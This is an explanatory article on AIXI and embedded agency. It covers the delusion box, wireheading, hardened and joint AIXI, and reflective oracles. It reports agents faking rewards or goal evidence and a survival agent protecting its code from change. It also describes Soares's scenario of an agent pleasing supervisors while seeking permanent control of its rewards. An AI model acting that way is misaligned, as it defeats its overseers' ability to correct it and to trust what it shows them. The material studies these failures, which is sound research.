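Wyeth's other reply is that AIXI receives its actions as a free input, so it has no need for a physical explanation of them.

The reply is strongest in a commenter's example, where AIXI is connected to a repeater that sends each output straight back as part of the next percept. A very short program can copy the outputs into the percepts, while a program that ignored the outputs would need many bits to produce the same sequence if the outputs are complicated. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI, which must also predict its own actions, can fail to learn even this environment if an adversary picks the actions, whereas AIXI's own mixture is guaranteed to learn it.

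Christiano's box is different because the agent there needs the physical theory anyway to predict the rest of its percepts. The theory covers the agent's computer, so it also gives the right outputs without extra code. The content of AIXI's actions adds nothing to Model 1's length, but Model 1 still needs code to feed those actions into the right wire. Receiving the actions as input helps Model 1 only if the agent can't get the same information from physics.

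Suppose each output is a binary choice whose result the agent later sees. If Model 2 can only give each result a probability of 1/2, Model 1's weight relative to Model 2's doubles with every choice, and Model 1 catches up after 10,000 choices. At one choice per second, this takes less than three hours. If Model 2 predicts the results as well as Model 1 does, Model 1 never catches up.

| What the agent knows about its computer | Model 1's gain per binary choice | Result |
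|---|---|---|
| It can neither calculate nor observe the next output | 1 bit | Model 1 catches up after 10,000 choices |
| It can calculate the next output | 0 bits | Model 2 stays ahead |
| It sees the part that sets the wire just before each output | 0 bits | Model 2 stays ahead |

It therefore matters whether the agent is AIXI itself or an approximation. Christiano first pretends that a physical computer could carry out perfect Solomonoff induction, but no computable universe contains such a computer. None of AIXI's hypotheses computes all of its choices from physics, so it has no complete version of Model 2. One commenter objected on these grounds that AIXI can't model itself at all. Christiano answered that he can't simulate himself either, yet he still believes that physics explains his behaviour. That answer is good for an approximation, which may hold such a belief without running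 the simulation, but weaker for AIXI, whose only beliefs are programs that make predictions.

Christiano suggests that an approximation of AIXI might avoid this problem because it can't fully simulate a world that includes itself. It can therefore check Model 2's predictions for only a few of the bits on the output wire, but Model 1's for almost all of them. If it treats every unchecked bit as a coin flip, it will favor Model 1, as in the top row of the table.

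But he doubts that a competent reasoner would treat the bits this way, because it would then have to abandon any theory too complex to calculate in full. A more sensible agent would assign a fixed probability to Model 2 always producing the right outputs. If that probability is 1%, Model 2 loses less than 7 bits once, instead of one bit with every choice.

The problem gets worse if the agent can see its own hardware. If it sees the component that sets the wire, both models have to predict that observation from physics. The signal on the wire then follows from what the agent has already seen, so using the agent's choice to set it gives Model 1 no advantage. In Bensinger's dialogue, AIXI's defender Xia proposes a transistor scanner as a source of self-knowledge, but this scanner would help Model 2.

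The figure of 10,000 bits is open to dispute. One commenter suggested that the output wire might be much easier to describe once a program has located the input wire, which Model 2 also has to do. Christiano agreed that this could reduce the figure substantially but thought the remainder would be large enough for the argument to hold. He may be right, since a gap of 300 bits would still give Model 3 a weight 2^200 times that of Model 1. The argument depends more on the agent having a physical theory that can account for its own outputs. An agent with only rough local knowledge, such as that its arm moves when told to, is closer to the repeater example and has good reason to think its actions matter. The danger is greatest for a capable approximation of AIXI that has learned a lot of physics and can observe its own circuits.

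### Code that someone else can read

Other problems arise because a calculation on a physical computer affects the world through more than its output. For example, someone can read the program. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised a bargaining game to show why this matters.

A robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and a trader called Omega has cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if Rob commits in advance to dropping its own cargo. Omega can't simulate Rob's large computer, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and trades only if they contain a particular short program that will obviously drop the cargo.

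A small hand-written program wins this game, but AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, can't win it no matter how often it plays. Its actions set only a single output register. Omega inspects the registers that hold the AIXItl program, and no action can replace that program.

AIXItl would fail here even if it knew exactly what Omega wants, because it has no means of providing it. One could connect AIXItl's output to its program registers, but Soares points out that the result would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl wouldn't apply. An agent that knew nothing about its own code would also probably ruin that code with an early experiment. A commenter suggested a safer arrangement in which AIXItl's actions are whole programs. The robot runs each program and then restores AIXItl from a backup. If the backup is outside the eight registers, AIXItl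 could give Omega what it wants and return after the trade.

Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur in practice, and that people would do no better in them. He imagines a doctor who will treat a patient's life-threatening illness only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. The patient couldn't produce most patterns on purpose, because people can't control individual neurons. The best the patient could do is concentrate on certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability, with an inner agent choosing what an outer one thinks about and observing the results.

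The comparison with people sets a fair standard of performance but is less convincing as evidence that the problem is rare. Anyone with access to a program can copy it and inspect it line by line, which isn't possible with a patient's brain. However, Soares's game requires a very specific arrangement of registers, which few real bargaining partners would insist on.

### The heat of thinking

A physical computer also gives off heat. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) builds its Heating Up game around this fact. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. Action P takes the one prize the box allows. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, which requires reversing a hash (finding an input that produces a given scrambled output) and therefore a huge amount of computing. The box has a thermometer and destroys itself and the prizes if the agent gives off too much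 heat. An agent that stays cool earns 1 for P and 10 for X, while one that gets too hot earns 0 for either.

Soares argues that no environment in Legg and Hutter's measure can represent the Heating Up game, since Υ ignores how an agent arrives at its actions. Suppose one machine has the answer to the hash stored in its memory and another finds it by a long search. If both always output the same actions, they have the same policy and the same Υ. But in the game, the machine with the stored answer gets ten prizes and the searching machine gets none.

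AIXItl would do badly in this game. In every cycle it runs all of its candidate programs, and none of its actions would reduce this computation. If the computation is enough to set off the thermometer, P and X both earn 0.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers the game a poor example. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will learn how they affect the environment. Suppose the agent can choose between searching for one second and resting, and its percepts include a temperature reading. The heat then appears in a percept after an action, just as the movement of a robot's arm would. The agent can learn to search in short bursts, let the computer cool in between, and collect all ten prizes. If the agent has no control over its calculations, Wyeth thinks the game is somewhat unfair, though an agent with experience of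 similar situations could still predict that it will overheat.

This is a good reply to the claim that an AIXI-like agent can't learn about its own heat, but it doesn't fix the measure. In Wyeth's version, searching is an ordinary action, but the calculation that decides when to search also gives off heat, and the environments in Υ still don't account for that heat. Wyeth acknowledges that the details depend on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

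He also proposes a harder version of the game, in which overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent didn't choose. This is action corruption, and Wyeth agrees that AIXI would not learn to predict it.

### The delusion box

The third error concerns the agent's goal. A robot that earns rewards for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon discover that it can earn them by driving in circles. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study an extreme shortcut of this kind, the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its percepts before it receives them.

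Ring and Orseau place the box between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the world. The world sends back an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

They then consider four agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different utility functions.

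| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake these observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible | Not consistently |

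The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can use the box to receive a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r its expected reward per cycle if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may also use it at a lower P. If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%.

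The goal-seeking agent can choose the box at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes three. If the agent assigns the box a probability P, faking is worth at least P/8 and reaching the goal honestly is worth at most 1/1,024, so the agent fakes the evidence when P is above 1/128.

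The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from observations it wrote itself, because they contain no information about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as expected, and that it may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence. But behaving as expected only means that the agent pursues knowledge, and people may not want a powerful machine to pursue knowledge above everything else.

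Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, but AIXI may stop exploring before then. They also present their claims as "statements" with supporting "arguments", because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

### An agent that only wants to survive

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

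In the main example, the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. If the original agent knows its environment, it programs the box to give it a reward of 1 in every cycle. It then receives the full reward exactly when its code is intact, so its utility function is the same as the survival agent's. It can change its reward without changing its other observations, so it can still watch for threats.

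The other agents that use the box face a harder choice. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations with predictable ones, which leaves it blind to anything that might alter its code. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before using the box, or it might pursue the real goal instead. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it has to keep learning as well as survive.

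Ring and Orseau's agent does everything it can to protect its code, while AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because the two agents are defined differently. In Ring and Orseau's model, every percept includes the code that will choose the next action, and the agent calculates the value of a future using whatever code will be running in it. AIXI's formula instead assumes that AIXI will go on choosing the best action in every future. The result shows what a reward-seeking agent might do if it understood, as AIXI does not, that its code could change. Ring and Orseau prove the equivalence only for this special case and for an agent that already knows its environment, but they expect it to hold more widely.

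### Valuing percepts instead of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) calls the delusion box "in a sense a formalization" of wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats neglected to eat so they could keep stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. The paper also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments aren't specific to AIXI. Even an agent with a perfect model of its own chip would have the same reason to use the box.

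Soares traces the problem to defining goals in terms of percepts. Suppose designers want people to be happy, so they give an agent video from a camera and reward it only when smiling faces appear. If the agent scores highly on Υ, it will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there, because its score depends only on what the camera shows.

Supervisors could punish the agent whenever they catch it tampering. Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to keep them satisfied while it looks for a way to take permanent control of the rewards. Supervisors could also make the input harder to fake, but they would then have to ensure that doing the real task was always the easiest way to get the reward. Soares thinks this is nearly impossible to guarantee. He cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design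 an oscillating circuit. The search instead produced a radio, which used the tracks on its circuit board to pick up and amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the distinction precise with two kinds of reward. The inner reward is what the agent would receive without interference, and the observed reward is what it does receive. A self-delusion function, which depends on the state of the world, maps the inner reward to the observed reward. If the agent fixes its sensor to report 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is. AIXI maximises the observed reward, so it has no reason to prefer an accurate sensor.

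### Replacing the rewards

Defenders of AIXI can reply that the theory doesn't require rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for a large class of goals. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and percepts, including histories that end. The agent keeps AIXI's universal mixture and chooses the policy with the highest expected u. The environments then only need to produce observations. This framework covers earlier proposals such as the knowledge-seeking agent.

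The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough opening stretch of any history must settle its utility to within any chosen margin. Wyeth and Hutter show what can happen otherwise with an agent that has a button it can use once. Pressing it in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, so waiting until cycle 10 gives 0.9 and until cycle 100 gives 0.99. Never pressing it gives 0. Waiting one more cycle is always better, so no policy is best. The function isn't continuous because waiting forever has a utility of 0, while histories that look the same for the first million cycles can have a utility of almost 1.

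An optimal policy always exists when the utility function u is continuous. If u is also lower semicomputable and never negative, and the agent assumes the worst about any lost probability, then the expected utility of the best policy is also lower semicomputable. Replacing rewards with a utility function therefore doesn't have to make the agent's values harder to approximate.

But a different utility function doesn't automatically protect the agent from the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it still uses the box because its goal depends only on its observations. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can also depend on the agent's actions. Suppose two histories end with the same picture of smiling faces, but in one of them the agent earlier placed a photograph in front of the camera. A utility function that depends on the whole history can assign 0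 to that history and 1 to the other. A sum of observed rewards would be equal for both if the rewards were the same.

This works for tricks that the designer has thought of. To deal with the rest, the utility would have to be computed from an estimate, based on the history, of what has probably happened in the world. Wyeth accepts that choosing a utility function that reflects human values is roughly as hard as aligning AI with those values. He thinks the generalised AIXI separates this problem from learning and planning but doesn't solve it.

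Soares shows how hard the task is even for a simple goal. Suppose we want an agent to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's hypotheses are programs, which need not label anything "carbon atom", so the utility function would have to pick out the atoms in whatever model of the world the agent has learned. If that model describes quantum fields, the match with our idea of an atom will be convoluted and full of exceptions. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem. It would arise even for an agent that stood outside its environment, as AIXI does.

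## Can AIXI learn about its own hardware if its definition is changed slightly?

Either of two small changes to AIXI's definition might let it learn that its choices depend on a physical machine. Hardened AIXI recomputes what it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference from the actions actually taken to the environment. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to actions and percepts as one sequence. Hardened AIXI handles a kind of interference well that standard AIXI can't learn about, while the results for joint AIXI are mixed.

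### A robot in a radioactive room

The interference is action corruption, in which a physical event makes the agent execute a different action from the one it chose. Wyeth gives an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site and the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer, making it misbehave.

Suppose the robot starts each shift in a shielded corridor, picks one of two rooms and then decides what to do there. In the radioactive room, scrubbing the floor earns 1 and anything else earns 0, but radiation replaces half of the robot's choices with a useless movement, so choosing to scrub earns 0.5 on average. In the other room, the robot reliably earns 0.7.

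Standard AIXI keeps going back to the radioactive room. Its history contains the executed actions, so a good shift appears as "scrub" followed by a reward of 1, and a spoiled shift appears as "useless movement" followed by 0. AIXI therefore sees no evidence that scrubbing is unreliable. When it plans the next shift, it assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, so it expects to scrub and earn 1. Wyeth describes this as "deliberation crowds out prediction", because AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them. Over 100 shifts it earns about 50 when it could have earned 70, and more shifts don't help.

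A camera wouldn't help either, because it would show the same useless movement that the record already contains.

AIXI treats the bad moves in its record as if someone else had made them and has now handed over control. It can learn about its environment from those mistakes, but they give it no reason to expect that it will make mistakes itself.

### Recomputing the past

AIXI's original definition allows a different response. It specifies the policy with the highest expected reward from the first cycle onwards. A history containing actions AIXI would not have chosen can't arise under that policy, so the definition doesn't determine what AIXI does after such a history. The obvious way to extend the definition is to have AIXI accept the recorded actions and choose the best action from there.

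Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether AIXI could learn from experiments on its computer that its thinking is physical. They eventually found that they had been assuming different extensions of AIXI. The less obvious one became hardened AIXI, which Wyeth named after the radiation hardening of electronics.

Hardened AIXI ignores the actions in its record and works out from the percepts alone what it would have chosen. AIXI's first action, a\*₁, needs no history. Given a\*₁ and the first percept, the agent can calculate the second action, and so on up to the present. If π is AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties, then

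a\*ₜ = π(a\*₁e₁ … a\*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁).

Hardened AIXI, π_H, always takes this action, whatever actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ the record contains:

π_H(a₁e₁ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁) = a\*ₜ.

If nothing has interfered, the recomputed actions match the recorded ones and the two agents behave identically. Recomputing takes about t times as long in cycle t, but near-best actions are no less computable than they are for standard AIXI.

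Suppose the robot has spent 20 shifts in the radioactive room and radiation spoiled ten of them. It chose to scrub every time because no other action there earns a reward. The table shows the probability of the 20 rewards under each of two theories of the room.

| Theory of the room | Given the recorded actions (standard AIXI) | Given the recomputed actions (hardened AIXI) |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing always earns 1 | 1 | 0 |
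| Scrubbing earns 1 half the time | 1/2^10 | 1/2^20 |

For standard AIXI, the evidence favours the theory that scrubbing always works, by a factor of about a thousand. For hardened AIXI, the first spoiled shift refutes that theory, so the agent expects 0.5 from the radioactive room and goes to the other room.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wyeth proved a general version of this. Let f be a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the chosen action and everything that has happened so far. Write f∘π_H for the behaviour that results when f acts on hardened AIXI's choices, and let μ be the true environment. We can also define a second environment, μ_f, that includes the corruption. It receives the chosen action, applies f to it, passes the result to μ and returns the percept. The theorem implies that

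V(f∘π_H, μ) = V(π, μ_f).

Hardened AIXI under corruption obtains exactly the value standard AIXI would if the corruption were part of its environment. In the example, μ is a room where scrubbing is always rewarded, f corrupts half the choices, and μ_f is a room where scrubbing is rewarded half the time.

Hardened AIXI's choices depend only on the percepts, so after the same percepts it chooses the same actions as standard AIXI would in μ_f. In both cases, f then turns these choices into executed actions, and μ turns the executed actions into percepts. Every sequence of percepts, and therefore of rewards, has the same probability in both cases.

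If μ and f are computable, μ_f is computable too, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses. Its shortest program is at most a constant longer than those of μ and f combined, so a simple kind of corruption in a simple world is quick to learn. Hardened AIXI can also learn to compensate for corruption. If a fault always swaps left and right, it learns that choosing left takes it right, and chooses left when it needs to go right.

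Hardened AIXI does as well as standard AIXI would in μ_f. Wyeth interprets the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals with computable corruption optimally, which is slightly too strong, because standard AIXI can itself do badly in a particular environment, for instance when a dogmatic prior stops it from exploring.

Discarding the recorded actions removes information about what actually happened, but the percepts can still include it. If the robot has a mirror, each percept shows which action its body carried out, and Wyeth's theorem still applies. Hardened AIXI then sees directly that it chose to scrub and that its arm did something else.

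This may be closer to how people remember their actions. Our percepts include the sound of our own words and the sight of our hands grasping things. It is less clear whether we also store a separate record of our decisions. Wyeth suspects we reconstruct them afterwards, as hardened AIXI does, though he admits his argument is far from rigorous.

### From electrodes to anvils

Unlike standard AIXI, hardened AIXI can treat interference with its chip as evidence that anvils are dangerous. Suppose its engineers teach it about the outside world and harmlessly tamper with its chip while it watches itself in a mirror. Whenever current flows through an electrode, its arm fails to do what the agent chose.

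A program that treats each failure as an unexplained exception has to list when the failures happened, which takes about 190 bits for 30 failures in 1,000 cycles. A program that already contains the physics of electric currents and circuits needs only the extra code that connects the chip to the arm. If that code is shorter than 190 bits, the physical explanation gets more weight, and every further experiment increases its advantage.

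Using the same physics, hardened AIXI can predict that an anvil crushing the chip would permanently stop the arm from responding, and that its rewards might then stay at 0 forever. It therefore has a strong reason to keep anvils away from its computer before any accident has happened, even though it never represents its choices as something the chip computes. As far as it can tell, it chooses from outside the world, and a crushed chip would prevent its choices from taking effect.

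Wyeth expects an agent that learns this much about its chip to avoid Christiano's problem, in which the agent concludes that physics moves its arm whatever it chooses. Hardened AIXI knows its recomputed choices exactly, while predicting them from physics would be very difficult. When nobody is tampering with the chip, theories in which the choice moves the arm predict the arm's movements better and gain weight. During tampering, their predictions are worse. Wyeth concludes that the agent believes it has free will exactly when it does.

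This argument is informal, and a scanner that showed the agent its own circuits would undermine it, just as in Christiano's case.

### Where the repair stops

The agent can count on learning only computable corruption, a condition that may fail if another AIXI decides when to interfere.

The engineers also have to do their experiments before they give hardened AIXI powerful tools, because an agent that hasn't yet seen any interference has no mismatch to learn from and may still crush its chip. Wyeth expects a handful of other tricks to be necessary in practice.

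The agent's only evidence that it is physical comes from interference that affects its performance. It might see a thousand computers, one of them running its own program, and still not consider that it could be one of them. Wyeth also thinks it can't do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from one's own existence as an observer. He isn't sure whether this would matter in practice or is only a philosophical objection.

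The most serious limit is that nobody has proved anything about approximations, which are all a real machine can run. Suppose a robot looked five moves ahead yesterday and went left. Today, with a faster computer, it looks ten moves ahead, recomputes yesterday's decision and finds that it should have gone right. The mismatch looks the same as corruption, although nothing interfered with the robot's choice. The robot might also notice that such mismatches become rarer after each upgrade, and conclude that more computing power protects it from corruption. Wyeth raises this possibility but couldn't prove it, because an approximation's choices may not settle down in an orderly way.

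A commenter pointed out that an approximation of AIXI can understand quite well what it would lose with less computing power, but can't work out what a version ten times smarter would do, let alone what that version would do after upgrading itself again. Wyeth agreed that improvements may be harder for the agent to understand than damage, and considers it an open question whether hardened AIXI can deliberately seek more computing power.

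### Joint AIXI

Hardened AIXI keeps AIXI's universal prior but changes which actions the agent feeds into it. Joint AIXI changes the prior itself, using hypotheses that assign probabilities to whole histories and so gain weight by predicting actions as well as percepts. This was Wyeth's first idea for fixing AIXI, and for a while he believed it had solved the problem, but he now calls it a worse theory of intelligence.

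Researchers had generally assumed, without detailed analysis, that an agent like this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter studied the question because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof even of the common claim that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent.

When joint AIXI considers an action aₜ, it gives each hypothesis ρ a weight proportional to

2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(a₁e₁ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁aₜ).

The history ends with the action that the agent is still only considering, so the weights on the hypotheses differ for each action. A hypothesis gets more weight when the agent evaluates an action that the hypothesis predicts.

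Suppose two theories start with equal weight. In the first, a careful maker built the robot, which goes left with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 whatever it does. In the second, a careless maker built the robot, which goes left with probability 0.1 and receives 0 whatever it does. When joint AIXI considers going left, the careful-maker theory gets 90% of the weight, so the expected reward is 0.9. When it considers going right, that theory gets 10%, so the expected reward is 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore goes left, although its choice has no effect on the reward. Standard AIXI expects 0.5 either way and is indifferent.

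This evidential reasoning looks foolish here because going left can't change who built the robot. Such reasoning can help, though, when the world contains copies of the agent.

### A pattern that any child could learn

The more surprising difficulty concerns prediction. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether Solomonoff's predictor can learn a regularity that covers only part of a sequence. Their main example is a sequence of pairs, such as 00 11 00 00 11 00, in which the first bit of each pair is arbitrary and the second copies it. They remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the copies. The question matters for machine learning because a program that learns to label pictures has to find the rule for the labels without learning to predict which picture comes next.

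Lattimore and colleagues proved that on some sequences of copied pairs, the probability that the usual universal prior, a semimeasure, gives to the correct copy never converges to 1. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the construction uses the prior's own predictions to pick the free bits so that, infinitely often, this probability is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. No program can generate such a sequence, because Solomonoff's bound would then apply and the errors would shrink to zero.

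Wyeth and Hutter turn the example into an environment by treating the free bits as actions and the copies as rewards. This environment is a repeater like the one in the reply to Christiano, and joint AIXI's prior can fail to learn it if an adversary picks the actions.

The failure also accumulates. Suppose that in infinitely many cycles the prior gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.9. After 44 of these cycles, the probability it gives the whole series of rewards is below 1%, and that probability keeps falling towards 0. This can't happen to AIXI's own mixture, because one of its hypotheses is "copy the action", which receives the actions as input. If that hypothesis takes 10 bits to write down, the mixture gives the correct rewards a probability of at least 1/1,024 however long the series gets, so its errors must shrink towards 0.

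Every hypothesis in joint AIXI's prior must assign probabilities to the actions, so none can consist only of the rule "copy the action". A hypothesis that treats the actions as coin flips loses half its weight with every binary choice, so a program that predicts the actions better can overtake it, even if that program gets the next reward wrong or stops before printing it.

The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that stop without printing any reward, not to programs that print the wrong one. Some researchers have interpreted this lost probability as a risk of death. On that interpretation, joint AIXI would keep assigning some probability to its next action killing it, even though its world only repeats its actions.

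The result may also depend on technical details of the prior. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, note that Lattimore and colleagues define the prior differently. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure also occurs for some, but not all, priors that meet their broader definition.

### What normalisation repairs

Solomonoff normalisation, which makes the prior's probabilities sum to 1, makes no difference in most of the theory, but it is decisive here. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised prior learns every partial pattern that a program can check and predict, no matter how an adversary picks the rest of the sequence.

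The proof bounds the weight of the programs that predict the wrong bit. A program can check the pattern, so it can stop each of these programs at its first mistake. Together, they therefore have at most a constant times the weight of the programs that print exactly this string and halt. Those halting programs make up a shrinking share of all the programs whose output begins with the string, so the wrong bit's share shrinks to 0.

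The claim that their share shrinks comes from an unpublished theorem that Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky communicated privately in 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version, so they proved the convergence themselves, using a game between two players who distribute probability over a tree of bit strings. Their proof also gave the first bounds on the speed of convergence.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the positive result to agents. If the environment is deterministic and keeps producing percepts, the normalised version of joint AIXI's prior learns to predict them, even if an adversary chooses every action. The table compares the three priors on the environment that copies the last action.

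| Prior | Does it learn to predict the copies? | Total error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI's, not normalised | Not always | Infinite |
| Joint AIXI's, normalised | Yes | Can grow without limit, but very slowly; the sum of the squared errors stays finite |
| Standard AIXI's | Yes | Finite, at most about 0.7 per bit of the environment's shortest program, plus a constant |

So normalisation restores learning but doesn't match AIXI's own mixture. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound on the squared errors also grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. Twenty more bits could multiply this bound by more than a trillion, whereas they add about 14 to the bound on the total error for AIXI's mixture. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable. They proved a bound that grows only polynomially for rules that just label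 the inputs they are given and run within a fixed time limit.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that avoids the failure. It keeps hypotheses about whole histories but updates their weights only on the percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives any series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it learns to copy too. But predicting actions correctly again doesn't raise a hypothesis's weight, and the prior was changed to fix that problem.

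The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and the radioactive room isn't one, because radiation strikes at random. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the result doesn't extend to random environments, though the question is open. Kusum has proved such an extension for a predictor with a reflective oracle. The proof compares this predictor with a hypothesis that follows the partial rule where it applies and uses the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With the oracle, this hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses. Kusum notes that this proof doesn't answer the question for the ordinary predictor.

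### When the agent picks its own actions

Both results about joint AIXI assume that an adversary chooses the actions. In practice, the agent would choose them, and the results would then imply much less.

The sequence of actions that defeats the prior is extremely contrived, and joint AIXI may never produce anything like it. No program generates such a sequence, but that doesn't rule it out, because AIXI-like agents aren't computable either. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. They treat the actions as adversarial only because they have found no useful guarantee about how the agent chooses them.

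The positive result doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the normalised agent will predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but as with standard AIXI, this doesn't guarantee good choices.

Joint AIXI would enter the radioactive room even if it correctly predicted its own behaviour. Suppose it has learned that its choices there go wrong half the time. It doesn't use this knowledge when planning, because its planning rule has it assume that it will pick the best action at every future step. It therefore evaluates the room as if it were certain to scrub, which gives a reward of 1, and goes in.

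Wyeth now prefers a different planning rule, in which the agent chooses only its current action and predicts its later actions as it would predict anything else. In the corridor, the agent predicts that it will fail to scrub on half of its visits, so it chooses the other room.

| Agent | Value it expects from the radioactive room | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIXI | 1 | Radioactive room |
| Hardened AIXI | 0.5 | Other room |
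| Joint AIXI, planning all its future actions | 1 | Radioactive room |
| Same beliefs, choosing only the current action | 0.5, if it has learned to predict its own actions | Other room |

The agent in the last row handles corruption of its later actions without recomputing its past, but it handles a fault in its current action less well than hardened AIXI does. If something always swaps left and right, the agent chooses left when it wants to go left, but ends up going right. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants to take if it is in control.

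The condition in the last row is harder to meet. To choose the right room, the agent has to predict its own later actions. But an agent built on the ordinary universal prior is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so nothing guarantees that it will ever learn to predict itself.

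## Can a universal agent have itself among its hypotheses?

A universal agent can have itself among its hypotheses if the agent and the programs it considers all use the same reflective oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. AIXI has no such oracle, and it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Researchers have designed several agents that use reflective oracles, and some of these also predict their own actions.

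### Two AIXIs and two pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Matcher gets a reward of 1 if the choices are the same, and Mismatcher gets 1 if they differ. Suppose both players are AIXIs and they repeat the game forever. Each player is part of the other's environment, so neither has a hypothesis that describes its environment correctly. Neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

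AIXI does not have itself among its hypotheses. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) called this a fundamental flaw, because a real agent's environment can contain other systems as powerful as the agent.

Game theorists had already met a version of the problem in 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other in an endlessly repeated game. They proved that if each player acts optimally on its beliefs and gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. They called the condition on probability a grain of truth.

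The hard part is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0.

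Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same type. For example, a player who expects the other to start defecting in round 10 should start in round 9. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, to the possible strategies, the best response may no longer be among them. It might be better to cooperate again after a defection to find out whether the opponent is forgiving, and none of these strategies does that. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

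### How a reflective oracle avoids the paradox

A more powerful ordinary oracle doesn't help. A halting oracle can determine which ordinary programs will halt, but it can't answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle, such as the agent itself. If it could, a program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong.

A reflective oracle takes a program T, an input and a probability p, and answers whether T outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. T may flip coins and may query the same oracle. The oracle has to follow two rules:

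- if T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always yes;
- if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always no.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

A program can query the oracle to check whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle returns yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

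- If q is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always say yes, so q would have to be 1.
- If q is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always say no, so q would have to be 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither rule applies, and the oracle may flip a coin.

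Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. If the query used a probability of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning would give q = 0.7, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.3.

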